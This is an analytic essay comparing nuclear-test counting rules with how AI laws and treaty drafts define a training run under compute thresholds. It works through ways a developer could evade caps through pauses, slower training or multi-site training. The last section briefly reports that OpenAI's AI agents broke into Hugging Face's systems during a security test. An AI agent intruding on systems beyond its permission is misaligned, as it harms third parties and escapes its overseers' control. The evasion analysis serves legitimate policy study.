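Counting the peaceful explosions by the PNET's rule instead would probably change the Soviet total very little, because engineers usually fired the charges of a series either together or minutes apart. The three charges on the canal route in 1971 are one entry in the Russian catalogue, and either rule would count them as one. On 24 September 1983, engineers at Astrakhan fired six 8.5-kiloton charges over 25 minutes, and either rule would count them as six. The IRIS list also includes two 3.2-kiloton explosions from 19 April 1987 that were about 28 kilometres apart. They were close enough to form a group under the PNET, but the second came five minutes after the first, so they count separately.

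Seismologists at Columbia University have compared Russian records of the Semipalatinsk site with the 1990 definition. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Nuclear Tests* reports that the records follow the definition with one exception, a test in a tunnel at Degelen Mountain. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program* notes that the official list of 715 tests gives no firing times or coordinates, so nobody could check the tests against the definition from that list alone.

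### What each count measures

The United States conducted 47 percent more nuclear tests than the Soviet Union, but it tested only 19 percent more devices.

A government has to announce each test, inspectors may attend it, and distant stations usually record it as one signal. The number of tests therefore shows how often a government used its right to test, and a yearly quota would limit that number. It is a poor guide to how many nuclear devices the government used up or how many chances its designers had to see one work, so counting devices is better for those purposes.

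If the government fires the three 60-kiloton devices together, it adds one test to its national total, but if it fires them 0.2 second apart, it adds three. The number of devices is the same either way, and the government's designers learn about as much.

Neither count is a good measure of the energy released. NRDC estimates the total yield of all Soviet tests at 285.4 megatons (millions of tons of TNT). Five atmospheric tests in 1961 and 1962 released 127.3 megatons (45 percent) of that. After 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union each released about 38 megatons, although the American list has 705 tests for that period and the Soviet total is 494.

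### India and Pakistan in May 1998

India announced three nuclear explosions on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May. Pakistan announced five on 28 May and one on 30 May. Neither country had joined the TTBT, but the Arms Control Association applies the treaty's definition to both so that their totals can be compared with those of other countries.

| Date | Announced explosions | Tests under the TTBT definition |
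|---|---|---|
| India, 11 May | 3 | 1 |
| India, 13 May | 2 | 1 |
| Pakistan, 28 May | 5 | 1 |
| Pakistan, 30 May | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 4 |

India has carried out three tests, including its first explosion in 1974, and Pakistan has carried out two. Each country used six devices in total, so India is ahead in a count of tests but level with Pakistan in a count of devices.

The Arms Control Association bases its count on timing. It describes the three explosions of 11 May and the five of 28 May as simultaneous, but does not give the distances between the devices. The count is therefore correct only if the explosions of each day fit into a circle two kilometres across. If one of the three Indian devices on 11 May was too far from the others, India conducted two tests that day and four in total. Distance is less likely to change the count under the PNET's rule, which groups simultaneous explosions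 up to 40 kilometres apart.

Outsiders can check the number of tests more easily than the number of devices. Seismologists can confirm that a large explosion took place on 28 May, but not that Pakistan fired five devices. The total of 11 explosions comes largely from what the two governments announced.

The Arms Control Association counts 2,056 tests worldwide. France conducted 210 of them, the United Kingdom and China 45 each, and North Korea six. The rest were American, Soviet, Indian and Pakistani. The British figure includes the 24 joint tests. Adding the extra devices in the American, Soviet, Indian and Pakistani tests raises the total to 2,412, assuming the other countries' tests used one device each.

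### Two small events in June 2020

In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres away, had measured a magnitude 2.75 event, which he called "a singular explosion" (Landay 2026, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*). China denied carrying out a test.

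The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs the station. On 17 February, its executive secretary, Floyd (2026), said that the monitoring network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart". The network can identify events consistent with nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and both events were far below that level. Floyd said that these data alone were not enough to determine the cause with confidence, so the two recordings are confirmed but a nuclear test is not.

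Later work has not settled the matter. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) lists three possibilities: a test too small for the network to identify, a test that the CTBTO's analysts missed, or no test at all. Yeaw says the signal was weak because China set off the device in a large underground chamber. The United States has since blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to detect such tests. On 1 October, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) still described the Chinese tests as alleged.

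Suppose that both events were nuclear explosions. They were 12 seconds apart, and the coordinates in the CTBTO's statement are about 59 kilometres apart. The weapon-test rule would count them as two tests, since they were much too far apart in both time and distance. Under the PNET they would be two individual explosions rather than a group, because they exceed its group limits of five seconds and 40 kilometres.

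The coordinates of such small events may be wrong by many kilometres, and the 12 seconds may be the gap between the signals at the station instead of between the events. Neither possibility would change the result under the PNET. P waves travel at roughly eight kilometres a second at this range, so 40 kilometres between the events could shift one signal by at most about five seconds. Events within 40 kilometres of each other must therefore have been at least seven seconds apart, which is too long for a group.

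If Yeaw is right that there was only one explosion, both rules count one test. He and the CTBTO disagree about what happened at Lop Nor, and no definition of a test can resolve that. The TTBT's 150-kiloton yield limit would not matter either, because nothing in the seismic record suggests a yield anywhere near it, and China is not a party to the treaty.

The relevant standard is the total ban, which China has signed but not ratified. It forbids every nuclear explosion, so a single one would violate it. A second would be another violation, whereas under a yield cap a second explosion can make an otherwise lawful one unlawful. Investigators would need to establish whether either event was nuclear. EFE's *CTBTO confirma que hubo dos detonaciones en 2020 en China* quotes Floyd as saying that the treaty provides ways to examine disputed claims and smaller explosions, but that governments can use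 them only once it enters into force.

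## What AI laws and proposals count as one training run

A nuclear device releases its energy in about a millionth of a second, whereas a developer may spend months training a large AI model and keep changing it after release. A law that applies only above a set amount of computing therefore needs a rule for which computing counts toward the same model.

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The main legal thresholds are 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) and 10^26 FLOP, ten times as many.

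### The stages that feed one model

Pre-training gives a model its general abilities, usually by training it to predict the next word or part of a word in a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

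The other two stages involve a second model. In synthetic data generation, an existing model produces text for training another. Generating the text can take a lot of computing without changing any weights. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the output of a larger "teacher".

When governments first proposed compute thresholds, they could almost ignore every stage of training except pre-training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that pre-training was then generally thought to use roughly 99 percent of training compute. By mid-2025, industry observers thought the later stages used 10 to 20 percent, and many expected that share to grow.

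Suppose a developer uses the following amounts of computing for one model.

| Stage | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| Synthetic data generation | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1 × 10^25 |
| Total | 10.6 × 10^25 |

No single stage reaches 10^26 FLOP, but the total is 1.06 × 10^26. A law with a threshold of 10^26 would cover this model if it added all the stages together, but not if it treated each stage as a separate run. Leaving out only the synthetic data would lower the total to 9.6 × 10^25, just under the threshold.

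Failed work raises a similar problem. Training often breaks down partway, and the developer restarts from a saved copy of the weights. If the developer in the example had to repeat a tenth of pre-training, the extra 0.75 × 10^25 operations would put the model over the threshold even without the synthetic data.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended leaving out repeated computations and abandoned branches of training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that these exclusions would let developers keep substantial parts of their work out of regulatory oversight. The Forum's method gives a better idea of what went into the finished weights, but it lets the developer decide which work counts as abandoned.

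### The EU's cumulative count

The EU's AI Act has the lowest of these legal thresholds. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer in the example would pass that threshold about 13 percent of the way through pre-training.

The threshold is less rigid than the nuclear treaties' 150 kilotons. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a company may contest the presumption and that the Commission may also designate a model as posing systemic risk. Passing the threshold brings further duties, such as notifying the Commission, but does not make the training unlawful.

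The Commission's July 2025 guidelines require providers to count the computing that contributes directly to changes in the weights, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The example therefore comes to the full 10.6 × 10^25.

Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes all later development by the provider, even after the model is on the market. Suppose a provider uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and another 10^24 each year for updates. After two years the total is exactly 10^25, and the first operation of the third year's update takes the model over the threshold.

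The EU thus adds together everything that goes into a single model, however long it takes, an approach that would have been unworkable for a nuclear test site. The Act's deadline applies only to reporting. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or the provider comes to expect that it will, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won’t sign code of practice*.

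The count works differently when another company modifies the model. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP.

A company that cannot establish the original model's training compute uses a fixed limit. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this limit as one-third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. A company that exceeds the limit must document its own changes. If the model has systemic risk, the company must also meet all the duties for such models.

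The EU's unit is therefore a model lineage, meaning a model and the earlier models and training stages its weights descend from. The guidelines go beyond lineage in their treatment of distillation, where a student model may start with entirely new weights rather than weights descended from its teacher's. Technology's Legal Edge reports that a distilled model still counts as general-purpose if the larger model behind it did, even if the distillation took little computing.

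These details may change. The law firm Orrick, which compared the draft and final versions of the guidelines in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), expected them to change further as the technology advances.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications.

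New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment copies California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word.

Neither definition mentions synthetic data. If the developer in the example left out the computing used to generate it, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model would not be a frontier model in either state. The developer could argue that generating text is neither a training run nor a modification of a model. A regulator could answer that the text existed only to train this model, so the computing behind it was part of training. The developer's argument fits the wording better, because the definitions list several stages and omit this one.

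The definitions are also unclear about models that one company trains and another trains further. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes the New York wording, which describes the later changes as those "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights, and a second company adds 2 × 10^25. If the first company's work counts, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the second company has a frontier model.

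It probably counts, because the definition includes "the original training run" without requiring the same developer to have carried it out. The second company could object that it trained only a small part of the model. Under the EU's one-third rule that objection would succeed, since the company used only 22 percent of the original compute, but the states' definitions have no such fraction.

The first version of New York's law applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, and also to models distilled from them. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed both the cost test and the distillation clause. If a developer now distilled a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP into a student whose own training took 10^25 FLOP, the student would probably not be a frontier model.

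Both states add up the computing across a model's lineage, with no limit on when or where it took place. New York's Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, but when it applies, computing in Texas counts towards the 10^26 threshold as much as computing in New York.

### The American reporting rules of 2023 and 2024

Earlier federal rules dealt with buildings and networks as well as models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on developing powerful "dual-use foundation models". Until the government set other technical conditions, this duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Dean Ball's Hyperdimensional essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* notes a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on DNA or RNA data.

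The order also required owners to report any computing cluster whose machines were in a single data centre, had network connections of more than 100 gigabits per second, and could together perform, in theory, 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would need about 11.6 days to reach 10^26 operations.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules for "any AI model training run" with more than 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2024). The threshold therefore applied to each run, whereas the order's had applied to each model. The proposal defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power" and gave pre-training and fine-tuning as examples.

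That definition leaves unclear whether pre-training and later fine-tuning are one process or two. The model in the example is below the threshold either way, because its pre-training, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning together total only 9.6 × 10^25 operations. Adding the computing used to generate synthetic data could take it over the threshold, but that computing probably would not count, because a model that is only producing text is not learning from data.

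The department was more exact about how to count operations. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two, so a developer could not halve its total by counting the pair as one.

The proposal also changed the cluster test by raising the network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that all the machines be in a single data centre. Suppose a company has two data centres 30 kilometres apart, each capable of 0.6 × 10^20 operations per second. Neither was large enough to report under the executive order, but a fast enough connection between them would probably have made them one cluster of 1.2 × 10^20 under the proposal.

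Both tests required the machines to be "transitively connected". If machine A has a fast connection to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster even if A and C have no direct connection. A cluster could therefore grow as long as each new machine had a fast enough connection to one already in it. The PNET links explosions in the same way, but by distance instead of network speed.

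Companies would have had to report every quarter on the runs and clusters they planned for the following six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would have covered plans up to 15 October. The six-month period determined only when a company would have to report a run. All of the run's computing would have counted toward the threshold, so a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations spread over ten months would have exceeded it even if less than 10^26 fell within any six-month period.

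The department estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before the department issued a final rule.

### Treaty drafts with a cap on training

The laws above let developers train models of any size as long as they meet certain duties. Some treaty proposals would instead prohibit training above a limit, much as the TTBT does for nuclear tests.

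The most detailed of these is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They believe that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction, and propose a US–Chinese agreement to halt its development. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do, so they would limit training compute instead.

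| Size of a training run | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Above 10^22, up to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed only with advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, if it is post-training | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues cite the TTBT's 150-kiloton cap as a precedent for numerical limits, but their draft agreement has no counterpart to the treaty's time and distance limits of 0.1 second and two kilometres. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters (its weights and similar values), including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It defines "post-training" as a training run after pre-training, or any training of a model that already existed when the agreement took effect.

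The separate limit on post-training exists mainly because of those older models. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. A cap on the whole lineage would prohibit even a small change to such a model, because its total already exceeds the cap. The draft instead allows small changes and prohibits large ones. A single post-training run on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, could add at most 2.5 percent to that total.

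But the definitions do not specify how to treat a series of post-training runs on the same model. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would total 9 × 10^23, nine times the post-training limit, without any single run exceeding it. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each run in writing, so they could stop the series. They would have no such power over a hundred runs of just under 10^22 FLOP each, which would total almost 10^24. An inspector who discovered such a series could argue that the hundred runs were one process, since the draft does not say when a process ends.

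The draft limits this second route by controlling chips. Any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which are Nvidia chips for AI data centres, is a "covered chip cluster" and must be in a declared facility open to inspection. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so the hundred small runs would also take about two years on the largest group that need not be declared.

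Chips belong to the same cluster if they meet any one of three conditions: they are in the same place, the connections between their host machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or they work together on a task over a network. The executive order had required both a shared location and a fast network. Under the draft, three servers with eight H100s each form a cluster if they are in the same building, even if they are not connected. Two such servers do not, because they have exactly 16 H100s in total and a cluster must have more than 16. Chips on different continents would form a cluster if they jointly trained a model.

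The draft also forbids governments to break up or conceal a cluster to escape the rules, and forbids anyone to rotate undeclared chips among sites to defeat monitoring. The reason for a split can therefore matter, unlike in the nuclear definitions, so an inspector might have to establish why a company moved eight chips to another city.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a different agreement, with an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Those responsible for AI computing would report their totals to the agency, which would set limits with the agreement of member governments and could lower those limits as training methods improved. Its oversight and standards would cover running a model as well as training it, and so would include computing done after the weights are finished, which a definition based on training runs leaves out.

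### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that lawmakers should stop trying to define the run or the model and instead regulate the company that develops it. They say that each question about counting has several plausible answers and that states may choose different ones. Besides asking about synthetic data and failed runs, they ask what would happen if a released model kept learning from its users. Its training would then never end, and all the computing used to run it might have to count as training.

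They also object that training compute is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which uses extra computing to reason before it answers. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some dangers, such as an employee sabotaging a company's safety systems or a spy stealing its training methods, also have little to do with any one model.

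As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered developer could report at regular intervals on new capabilities in all its models, and nobody would need to decide when one training run ends and the next begins.

This trigger reintroduces a time limit because it adds up a company's spending within each calendar year. A company might spend $700 million from July to December, another $700 million from January to June, and nothing in the six months before or after. Although it would spend $1.4 billion in twelve months, the trigger would not apply because it would spend only $700 million in each calendar year. The 0.1-second window for nuclear tests can't be exploited this way because it has no fixed starting point.

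| Rule or proposal | Unit | Time limit on what to add up | Location or network test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model lineage | None | None |
| California's SB 53 | Model lineage | None | None |
| New York's amended RAISE Act | Model lineage | None | None |
| Executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Model; also a site | None | One data centre and over 100 gigabits per second |
| Commerce Department proposal of 2024 | Run; also a cluster | None | Over 300 gigabits per second |
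| Scher and colleagues | Run; also a cluster | None | Same place, over 25 gigabits per second, or joint work |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Company | One calendar year | None |

A developer could also manipulate company boundaries by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries so that none reaches $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example in banking and labour law. They also expect such an attempt to be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

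Supporters had already argued for compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, called training compute the most suitable measure available for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* describes it as relatively easy to define, measure and verify, and as directly connected to hardware. The list of disputed cases weakens the claim that it is easy to define. The connection to hardware is a stronger argument, because an inspector can count chips in a data centre, while research spending appears only in a company's accounts.

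A company trigger can also miss a dangerous model from a smaller developer. The suggested rule would not cover a company that spent $300 million in a year, even if most of it went into one very large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach might not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread well beyond the leading companies. In the findings of SB 53, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislature also accepts that smaller companies' models may one day require further legislation.

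A law can combine the two approaches, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a sensible intermediate step. California's SB 53 does this. It covers only developers with a model above 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of a "large frontier developer" with one based on revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports.

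A treaty that prohibits large training runs could not rely on a company trigger alone, because a company's spending can determine who has to file reports but does not show whether a particular model exceeds the cap. Inspectors would still have to decide which computing to add together.

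## Time and location limits applied to AI training

The nuclear negotiators decided which explosions to add together by when and where they happened. To see whether inspectors could do the same with AI training, suppose a treaty prohibits any training run above 10^26 FLOP, and a laboratory wants to train a model that needs more. It pre-trains the model for 60 days with 7 × 10^25 FLOP, waits 30 days, and then spends 40 days and 6 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning with the same weights. The two stages total 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, 30 percent over the cap. The laboratory has broken the treaty only if they count as one run.

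### A 90-day window

Work on this model lasts 130 days from start to finish, so under a 90-day total-span rule it counts as two runs, of 7 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Both runs are lawful, even though together they produce a model that the cap was supposed to prevent.

A regulator might count individual operations instead of whole stages, so a window could include only part of a stage. In this example, the 90 days with the most computation are the last 90, which contain the final 20 days of pre-training and all of the reinforcement learning. They total about 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP, still under the cap.

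Counting the operations in a 90-day window can also miss part of a single unbroken training stage. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) puts the training time of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 90 to 100 days. If a developer spread 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP evenly over 100 days, no 90-day window would contain more than 9.9 × 10^25. A developer can therefore get around a time limit by training more slowly, whereas nobody can prolong a nuclear explosion to do so.

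### A 60-day gap

A successive-gap rule with a limit of 60 days works better in this example. The pause between the two stages lasts 30 days, so the rule counts them as one run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which the treaty prohibits.

The laboratory could avoid the limit by waiting 61 days instead of 30. Its chips could train something else in the meantime, so the main drawback would be a later release. According to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, the computing used to train the largest models has recently grown about fivefold a year, or about 30 percent every two months. A company in a close race might not want to fall that far behind, but a government that wanted the model for its own use might not mind.

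The rule must also specify which work can be joined across gaps into one run. If it joins everything a laboratory trains, three unrelated models of 4 × 10^25 FLOP each, trained with a few weeks between them, become one run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The laboratory would then break the treaty even though none of its models reaches half the cap. If a laboratory never went 60 days without training, all its models would count as one run that never ends.

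A rule that combines only training on the same weights would keep unrelated models separate. But the shared weights would then determine which training is counted together, and the 60-day limit could only remove computing from the total. Without the limit, the rule would count the whole model lineage, as the EU's AI Act does for a provider's own models, and the laboratory could not lower its total by waiting.

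| Rule applied to the example | Largest total that counts as one run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day window, whole stages | 7 × 10^25 FLOP | Lawful |
| 90-day window, individual operations | 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP | Lawful |
| 60-day gap, same weights | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | Prohibited |
| 60-day gap, same weights, after a 61-day pause | 7 × 10^25 FLOP | Lawful |
| Model lineage, no time limit | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | Prohibited |

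### Adding up everything at a site or company

A treaty could avoid defining a run by limiting the total training at one site, or by one company, in any 90-day period. A developer could not get around this rolling limit by calling the second stage of training a new run or the result a new model, because the total would include both stages whatever they are called.

The disadvantage is that it adds together the computation used for unrelated models. In December 2025, Lee calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-sized training runs every month, or about 70 in the time OpenAI took to train GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that such a site can train at about 3 × 10^20 FLOP a second. The site would reach 10^26 FLOP in less than four days and then have to stop training until its 90-day total fell, even if it had spent those days on a dozen small models for different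 customers.

The same rule is too lenient for a developer with one large model. A company that trains the same weights with 9 × 10^25 FLOP every 90 days, at an even pace, never exceeds the limit. After four such periods, it has used 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train the model.

If the limit applies to each site, the developer could also divide the work by pre-training the model at one data centre and moving the weights to another for reinforcement learning. A limit on the whole company would prevent this, but one company could still pre-train the model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and sell the weights to a second company, which could add the other 6 × 10^25 without either company exceeding its limit.

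### A limit per month is a limit on speed

With a rolling sum, a limit on computing in a given period is also a limit on average speed. A period of 30 days has 2,592,000 seconds, so a cap of 10^26 FLOP in any 30 days allows an average of:

10^26 ÷ 2,592,000 ≈ 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second

A developer that trains at 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 29 days and breaks the rule, but one that trains at 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP per second never breaks it, however long the training continues. After a year at the slower rate, the developer has used 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP to train its model, twelve times the number in the treaty.

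| Length of the rolling period | Highest steady speed (FLOP per second) | What one model could take in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.7 × 10^20 | 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 30 days | 3.9 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 90 days | 1.3 × 10^19 | 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 365 days | 3.2 × 10^18 | 10^26 FLOP |

The longer the period, the more the rule resembles a cap on the model itself. A short one is mainly a limit on hardware.

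Some governments might want a limit on speed because it would slow development and give them more time to respond. Inspectors could enforce it by counting chips. A speed of 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP a second corresponds to about 39,000 H100s running at full theoretical speed, based on the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume in their draft agreement. But a developer with fewer chips could still train a model of any size by taking longer, so a treaty meant to prevent models above 10^26 FLOP would need another rule.

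### Training in more than one place

A location limit would count computing as part of one run only if it took place within a set distance, such as the two-kilometre circle for weapon tests or the 40-kilometre links for peaceful explosions. Such a limit would suit a model trained on one campus. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) at the Stargate data centre in Texas, though this does not rule out further training elsewhere.

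Other developers have already used several sites to train one model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across more than one data centre, though neither company has published the distances between them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and that NVIDIA tested training a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

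These projects use a method called data parallelism, in which each site trains a complete copy of the model on a different share of the data. The sites then exchange the changes they have calculated, combine them and apply the result to every copy. All the copies then match again, so training at several sites produces one set of weights.

If a developer divides 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP equally between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, each performs 6 × 10^25. Either nuclear distance limit would count this as two lawful runs, even though the developer would end up with one model trained with more compute than the cap allows.

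A developer could get past the 40-kilometre limit with almost no extra expense or delay. Epoch AI estimates that laying a large private fibre-optic connection costs about $60,000 a kilometre, and a signal takes about five microseconds to travel each kilometre. Moving a second data centre from 39 to 41 kilometres away would add about $120,000 to the price of the cable and delay each signal by another ten microseconds.

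Epoch AI designed a hypothetical training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The sites would exchange updates roughly every five seconds. Spreading the run out would add at most five days to a 100-day run and less than one percent to the cost of building the data centres. Each site would exceed the cap of 10^26 FLOP by itself. But a developer with 23 equal sites, all more than 40 kilometres apart, could train a model with almost 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP and keep every site under the cap.

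This was a theoretical exercise. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses until they cannot get enough electricity in one place. A network of sites adds points of failure and requires permits in several states. Companies are nevertheless preparing to train across several sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel as saying that Microsoft alone had signed deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres with fibre. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* quotes Microsoft's Mark Russinovich as calling training across data centres "inevitable" at the scale models are reaching.

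### Slow connections and scattered computers

Newer methods need much less communication. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in April that it had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of only two to five gigabits per second.

The training method Decoupled DiLoCo lets each group of chips train its own copy of the model without waiting for the others. A central program collects parts of the weights from the groups that are ready, merges them and sends the result back. If a group fails, the others continue, and the failed group receives the merged weights when it returns. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, simulates 2.4 million chips with frequent failures. The chips spent 86 percent of the time on useful training when divided into 16 groups, compared with 40 percent when they all worked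 as one group. The team's actual experiments used only thousands of chips, so they don't show that the method works equally well for the largest models.

*DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method can pre-train a model with 107 billion parameters over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

These results also weaken rules that identify a cluster by its connection speed. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal required more than 300 gigabits per second, and the draft by Scher and colleagues sets the threshold at 25, so Google's four regions would probably not have counted as one cluster under either threshold. The draft would still include them because it also covers chips that work together on a task. That condition depends on what the chips are doing, so an inspector could apply it however far apart they are.

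Volunteers and small companies have trained models on computers scattered across the internet. Epoch AI estimates that the largest of these pre-training runs used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models. The largest active network it found, Templar, ran at about 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second. At that rate, it would take about three and a half years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

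Training spread across many sites is also less efficient. For one widely used method, using eight groups of computers instead of one has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need about six times as many operations as a single data centre to get the same result. Training over the internet has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI doubts that such networks will collect enough computers to catch up this decade. For now, a location limit would mostly help large companies that own several data centres.

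Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across locations than pre-training, because most of the work is having the model attempt problems. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project by the company Prime Intellect, computers in many places generated the attempts with slightly outdated weights and sent them back for training. Generating the attempts took four times as much computing as updating the weights. If a developer divided a reinforcement learning stage of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the same way, a rule limited to the site where the weights were updated would cover only 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the total.

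### OpenAI's paused run and shelved model

Events at OpenAI in 2026 show how a developer itself decides what belongs to one run or model. In the summer, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its "largest planned frontier RL run" was still on hold. It restarted "the large frontier RL run" on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

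OpenAI did not publish a name or size for the run. It identified the run by its place in the company's plans and treated it as the same run before and after the hold, which lasted more than two weeks. A gap limit of 14 days would have split any training before the hold from the training after it, while a limit of 60 days would probably have counted both as one run.

The public statements don't make clear whether there was any training before the pause to join to the training after it. A "planned" run may not have begun, while "restarted" suggests that it had. The number of runs is also unclear, since Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company using the plural "runs". An inspector would need OpenAI's records to find out which weights the training started from and how many operations it had already used.

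A 60-day gap rule applied to the whole company would have given a different result. OpenAI returned to smaller-scale training after the two-week pause, so its work would have counted as continuous.

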